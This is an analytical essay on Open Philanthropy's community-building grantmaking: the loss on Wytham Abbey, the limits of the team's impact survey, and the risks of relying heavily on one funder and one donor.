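EVF bought Wytham Abbey on 1 April 2022. The house hosted seven groups on a trial basis by that June and about 30 workshops and conferences over the following year, according to EVF's report for the year to June 2023. EVF planned about 40 for the next year but held about 20. One organiser held a retreat there on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He thought the location had helped attract some of the best people in the field, though he disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded his organisation.

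In March 2024 EVF decided to close the project and sell the house. In the forum thread *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation*, the Open Philanthropy employee who had reviewed the venue wrote that it cost more to run than its events were worth by the funder's stricter standard, even without counting the money tied up in the building. It would have comfortably met the standard in force before November 2022. Bad publicity was among the reviewer's ten most important considerations but not the top three, and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms was a bigger problem. Cotton-Barratt guessed that closing would look sensible in 2026 but mistaken by the early 2030s, because he expected demand for the venue to grow.

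Whatever influence Zabel's and Rose's positions gave EVF, they didn't keep the money coming.

EVF first listed Wytham Abbey at the price it had paid, then cut the price heavily on the advice of property experts. The sale closed in November 2025. EVF's accounts give the price as £6 million, while Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives £5.95 million, presumably the same figure before rounding.

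EVF had bought the house with £14,976,340 of the grant, so it lost about £9 million on the sale, or 60% of what it paid. Zabel's team had expected to risk only a few million pounds and had thought EVF was unlikely to lose most of the investment. The remaining £2.3 million or so of the £17.3 million grant was for renovation and running costs, which a sale would not recover. If EVF spent all of it, the project's net cost was about £11.3 million. That is roughly £200,000 for each of the 57 or so events, compared with about £75,000 for the most expensive hired venues in Zabel's range. The gap would have been smaller if EVF had used the house regularly for ten years instead of two.

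Running costs were high even apart from the loss on the building. According to its accounts, EVF spent £964,251 from the fund for the Abbey in the year to June 2024, or about £48,000 for each of that year's events, which is near the middle of the range Zabel gave for hiring a venue. The comparison is rough because the spending may include staff and repairs, but it suggests that owning the house saved little or nothing on each event.

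The resale estimate was wrong, but that isn't much evidence that Zabel's position on the board biased her. Forum users with no stake in the grant made similar mistakes. One expected a loss of $1 million to $3 million, and another thought EVF would get at least half its money back even in the worst market. Few people want to buy a Grade I-listed manor, so an owner who needs to sell one may have to accept a low price. The resale value was supposed to protect the money if the project failed, but EVF was also most likely to be selling under pressure then.

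Jason had assumed that approval by other people at Open Philanthropy would act as a check. Alexander Berger, its co-chief executive at the time, later wrote that he had been mistaken not to object. He had seen no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself and concluded that it wasn't his place to stop the grant. He hadn't foreseen that a building people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would damage the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it. Zabel had missed that risk too, so the extra layer of approval didn't catch it.

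## Did too much depend on one funder that judged its own results?

The sale of Wytham Abbey showed that Zabel's team had badly overestimated the house's resale value. Most of the team's other grants can't be checked this way, because a student's change of career has no market price. The team had to estimate those results itself, and many of the organisations it judged had few other funders.

### What the team measured

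The team judged a grant by how far it moved promising people into its priority areas per dollar or hour spent. A headcount was not enough, because the team thought some careers were worth far more than others.

The main published evidence is the team's late-2020 survey, which Zabel had cited in favour of events. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) says that he and Zabel invited 242 people, of whom 217 replied. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields had suggested people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, and Zabel then applied her own judgement to the list. The survey took around three hours, and each respondent could take $200 or give it to charity.

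Respondents reported which of 34 organisations, writings and groups had most increased the good they expected to do. Organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit, writings 20% to 30%, and local groups and discussion sites 10% to 20%. Another question let respondents credit individuals too, and about 30% of that credit went to conversations with particular people. 80,000 Hours, CEA and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer did well on several measures. Four student groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, together received 40% to 55% of the credit given to groups. Rose had thought it plausible that a few projects would prove over a hundred times as influential as the rest, but the differences were much smaller.

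Many of the results weight each respondent by advisers' estimate of the expected value of that person's career, so one person with a weight of 100 counts as much as two people with 50. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher. If nine respondents have a weight of 50 and a tenth has 450, a project that helped only the tenth earns as much credit as one that helped each of the other nine by the same amount. This makes sense if the weights are right, but the funder's opinion of people affects the results twice, first in choosing whom to ask and then in deciding how much each answer counts.

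Rose stressed that the weights were rough guesses, and didn't plan to publish them. When he dropped the bottom 30% of respondents, the main results barely changed. This suggests the results didn't depend much on the people his advisers hardly knew, but it doesn't show how much they depended on the few respondents with very high weights.

He also acknowledged that the survey mostly collected success stories. People who tried AI safety and gave up, or disliked their first meeting and never went back, were unlikely to get an invitation. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people whom the projects never reached, so it can't show what the respondents would have done otherwise. Some advisers worked at organisations on the list, and leaders of several of those organisations commented on the survey's design. Six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it.

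In a comment on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024), by the research group CEARCH, a former major donor to 80,000 Hours described two kinds of people who might be missing. One stops donating on hearing that their career matters more, then can't get any of the recommended jobs. The other leaves valuable work in another field for a well-paid AI job and can't say how it helps. The examples were invented, but he said he had met many more such people in recent years, though he allowed that his circles might be unusual. The person with the AI job could easily appear as a success in a survey like Rose's.

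Timing may be the survey's most serious limitation. Rose thought most of the effects in the survey had happened between 2015 and 2018, and Zabel took over in 2019. The survey therefore provides evidence about the organisations she inherited, but almost no evidence about the scholarships and paid student organisers that critics later objected to.

### Less time on evaluation

By March 2022, the team had shifted time from evaluating grants to creating new programmes, for several reasons Zabel gave. She knew the regular grantees well and thought a fifth evaluation of the same organisation would teach her much less than the first. The team's research, some of it unpublished, suggested that earlier grants had brought in promising people at a reasonable rate. Longtermist funding had also grown so much that she expected most of what the team wanted to fund to meet the standard for a grant.

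Evaluation is worthwhile only if it might change a decision, and Zabel thought it seldom would. She thought even close decisions usually mattered little, because if a grant is worth almost exactly as much as the next best use of the money, wrongly making or rejecting it loses almost nothing. Further investigation does sometimes show that a grant is excellent or harmful, but she thought this was rare.

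This reasoning works while money is plentiful. But Zabel also believed that her best grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as her worst, so telling them apart would matter a great deal once the team couldn't fund both. That happened eight months later, when FTX failed and Open Philanthropy had to rank its longtermist grants against a stricter standard. More evaluation during the boom would presumably have made the ranking easier.

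In the comments on her post, Zabel wrote that she was mostly very satisfied with her own record. She said that grants with disappointing results far outnumbered good grants she had turned down. She also reported few serious missed opportunities and about as few grants that had done real harm, but she didn't name the harmful ones.

She also said she would be much more pessimistic about the value of much of her team's work if growth in the EA and longtermist community didn't start to pick up within a year or two. FTX's collapse made this test hard to apply, since it would probably have slowed growth however good the grants were.

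Zabel expected that as her team grew, she would know less about each project herself and rely more on metrics and trust, which would increase the risk of favouring whatever was easy to measure. One reader worried that grantmakers would also start judging applicants by reputation, because that is quicker than investigating a stranger. Zabel agreed that this needed watching. When she warned about motivated reasoning, she meant her reluctance to believe the bleakest forecasts about AI. She didn't discuss the temptation to think well of one's own grants, even though her growing confidence in hers was a reason for checking them less.

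### Who checked the work?

Grantmakers and their colleagues did most of the checking. Zabel, who had the final say on her team's strategy, designed the survey with Rose, and their teammate Bastian Stern checked the data. Karnofsky's review after FTX covered more than one team, but Open Philanthropy staff did the ranking.

A reader asked Zabel whether Open Philanthropy would fund a "red team", a group that sets out to find flaws in EA and longtermism. In reply, she offered to support well-informed criticism. She thought criticism that changes minds was among the most valuable kinds of writing, but that a critic would need to understand EA deeply, accept its goal, and have very good epistemics.

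Accepting the goal is a fairly mild condition. A critic could meet it and still reject longtermism, concern about AI risk and every grant the team made. It does exclude people who think maximising good is the wrong aim, and insiders are unlikely to think of those people's objections on their own. The condition about epistemics may exclude more critics in practice, because the funder decides who meets it. Someone measuring results wouldn't need to meet either condition. An economist with no interest in EA could compare the careers of applicants who narrowly won a scholarship with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

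Few outsiders did this kind of work. As late as 2026, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* listed Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, as the only impact-focused evaluator covering AI risk or charities that build the EA movement. The other organisations it named in those fields were grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving itself. CEARCH studied the area from outside for a group of smaller donors, but mainly tracked where the money went. It thought community building might be less valuable than other spending unless organisations could produce externally checked analyses showing real results and not just engagement.

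In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, criticised how AI safety funders assess applications. He wanted them to score each one against written criteria, as he had done with grants for homelessness services. A malaria funder can see whether fewer people get malaria, but an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so AI funders learn little from results. One grantmaker told him that applicants would optimise for the scores, which is close to Zabel's worry about measurement. Green-Lowe answered that funders could overrule a misleading score if they wrote down why.

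Open Philanthropy had just turned down his group, and a different team from Zabel's made its AI policy grants. Recruitment is somewhat easier to track than policy work, because it is clear whether people have taken jobs in the field. But it is just as hard to tell whether their work there makes a catastrophe less likely.

### How much came from one funder

CEARCH counted $419 million of "meta" funding in EA between 2021 and 2023, meaning money for recruitment, fundraising and research into priorities, rather than for direct work. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of it, or about 71%. The total excludes FTX grants, which were still subject to repayment claims, and includes spending by Open Philanthropy teams other than Zabel's. Open Philanthropy also gave money to the next largest funders, GiveWell and EA Funds, so the real dependence was greater than 71%. Will MacAskill put the share of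 movement-building money at around 70% in 2023. He added that anyone planning a project of $1 million a year or more probably needed Open Philanthropy's support.

The figures for AI safety are less reliable. A wiki page, *Longtermist Funders*, puts Coefficient Giving's share of external funding at about 60%, but the estimate is unsourced and deserves little weight.

When one funder is this large, its staffing problems affect the whole field. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving in that area. But when staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready for funding.

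### Critics who need grants

In January 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists published *Doing EA Better* under the name ConcernedEAs. Most of them worked on existential risk, where they called Open Philanthropy's role "almost hegemonic". They argued that this dominance silenced critics even if funders sincerely welcomed criticism. A researcher who depends on grants sees that few unorthodox projects get money, and that grantmakers tend to share similar views and know one another. If one funder decides that the researcher is unsound, the others may hear about it. It is safer to drop a critical project before applying, and then the funder never learns of it.

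Their main example was *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. According to ConcernedEAs, the pair lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and senior researchers tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. In this account, colleagues acted on their own guesses about what funders would dislike, without any funder threatening them. A funder can't easily stop that by promising to be tolerant. In a forum comment, ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that public criticism wouldn't damage their careers.

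ConcernedEAs were anonymous, so readers couldn't check much of what they described. A grantmaker could also reply that critical projects rarely get funded because few good ones apply. But if ConcernedEAs were right, there would also be few applications, so counting the critics who received grants wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

ConcernedEAs supported a plan by Cremer to move funding decisions to larger groups within five years, starting with small sums. In one part of the plan, randomly chosen members of the movement would have reviewed an existing committee's decisions. These reviewers would have known less about the grantees than Zabel did, but they would have had less reason to view the grants favorably.

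### Separating from EA Funds

*EA Funds organisational update* announced a smaller step that Open Philanthropy took in August 2023. EA Funds was a project inside EVF that collected donations and regranted them. Asya Bergal chaired its Long-Term Future Fund and Max Daniel chaired its EA Infrastructure Fund, and both worked under Zabel at Open Philanthropy. As an EVF trustee, Zabel regularly met the head of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, to hear updates and give advice. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year.

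After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy staff approached Parikh about making EA Funds more independent. Daniel and Bergal planned to step down as chairs in August and October, respectively. Parikh would stop meeting Zabel and instead meet another EVF trustee, one who didn't work at Open Philanthropy.

One of Parikh's reasons supports ConcernedEAs' theory. Several of his fund managers, whose job was to make independent decisions about grants, had thought EA Funds should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views than either he or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker considered necessary.

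Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Zabel wrote that the aim was to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy, and that the match shouldn't necessarily be read as a strong endorsement. She wanted to support different grantmakers to guard against her team's blind spots, while saving money for the projects her team thought best. The match excluded very large donors because she didn't want the funds to become more dependent on them.

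Open Philanthropy still provides two-thirds of the money under such a match. Other donors had previously provided most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so the new terms could have raised Open Philanthropy's share for a while. But the amount it gave now depended on how much the fund raised from others. Parikh expected the fund to raise about $720,000 in six months, which the match would bring to $2.16 million, but he thought it could usefully spend $6 million.

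By 2026, CEA had taken over EA Funds. CEA was itself a long-standing Open Philanthropy grantee.

### When the donor changes course

The separation did not change where Open Philanthropy's own money came from. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and to stop entering new ones by default. It would not fund research into whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy staff had wanted to explore. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise, and called such heavy reliance on one funder, especially for catastrophic risks, a "structural risk".

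The change also affected support for the rationalist community, a movement centred on the forum LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. In 2022, Zabel had wanted to expand this support because many of the people she valued most said the community had helped them. Two years later, Moskovitz told LessWrong's Oliver Habryka that rationalists who wanted freedom in how they spent money should find funders who believed more in their approach.

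Moskovitz explained that grants used up his limited attention and energy as well as his money, because he felt responsible for them and had to defend them. He had first tried to make narrower cuts, but couldn't predict well enough which grants he would regret. He added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." The main donor had therefore reached his own verdict on the funder's judgement, but there was no published evaluation that anyone else could compare it with.

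Habryka thought the damage went well beyond the lost grants. He argued that people who need funding will avoid ideas that might embarrass the donor, including ideas that deserve serious thought. He expected Open Philanthropy's staff to adapt too, because they have to stay aligned with Good Ventures. He therefore expected their cost-effectiveness estimates to be least reliable where Good Ventures has strong opinions about reputation. If he is right, a funder that relies on one donor will find it especially hard to judge its own results.

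Habryka wasn't a neutral observer, since Open Philanthropy had cut funding for some of his organisation's work. He also complained that it had discouraged him from building grant programmes for other donors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Open Philanthropy's money would have made those programmes more independent, since Jaan Tallinn, another wealthy donor, already backed them. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost in finding other funders. He also accepted that his decisions had unintentionally made people more cautious.

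In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser replied in *lukeprog's Quick takes* to what he considered misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks. He led its grants for AI governance, so he wasn't speaking for the team Zabel had led. He wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had rejected a project were wrong, and that it often rejected a project only because another funder suited the project better. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also said it spent most of its AI money on developing talent and basic knowledge because it was so unsure which dangers mattered most and what would reduce them.

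Muehlhauser also said that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors and in the past year had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on catastrophic risks. He hoped that several funders as large as Good Ventures would eventually enter the field.

Habryka replied that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year. Other donors gave about $100 million in 2024, which would make Good Ventures' share about 86%. Habryka's figure would be higher because he discounted gifts that the other donors would have made anyway. On either estimate, the other donors couldn't have replaced Good Ventures.

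On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider research on digital minds, and would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a large change, because it was working more with other donors by then. But a researcher who had wanted to study digital minds in 2024 might already have chosen another career.
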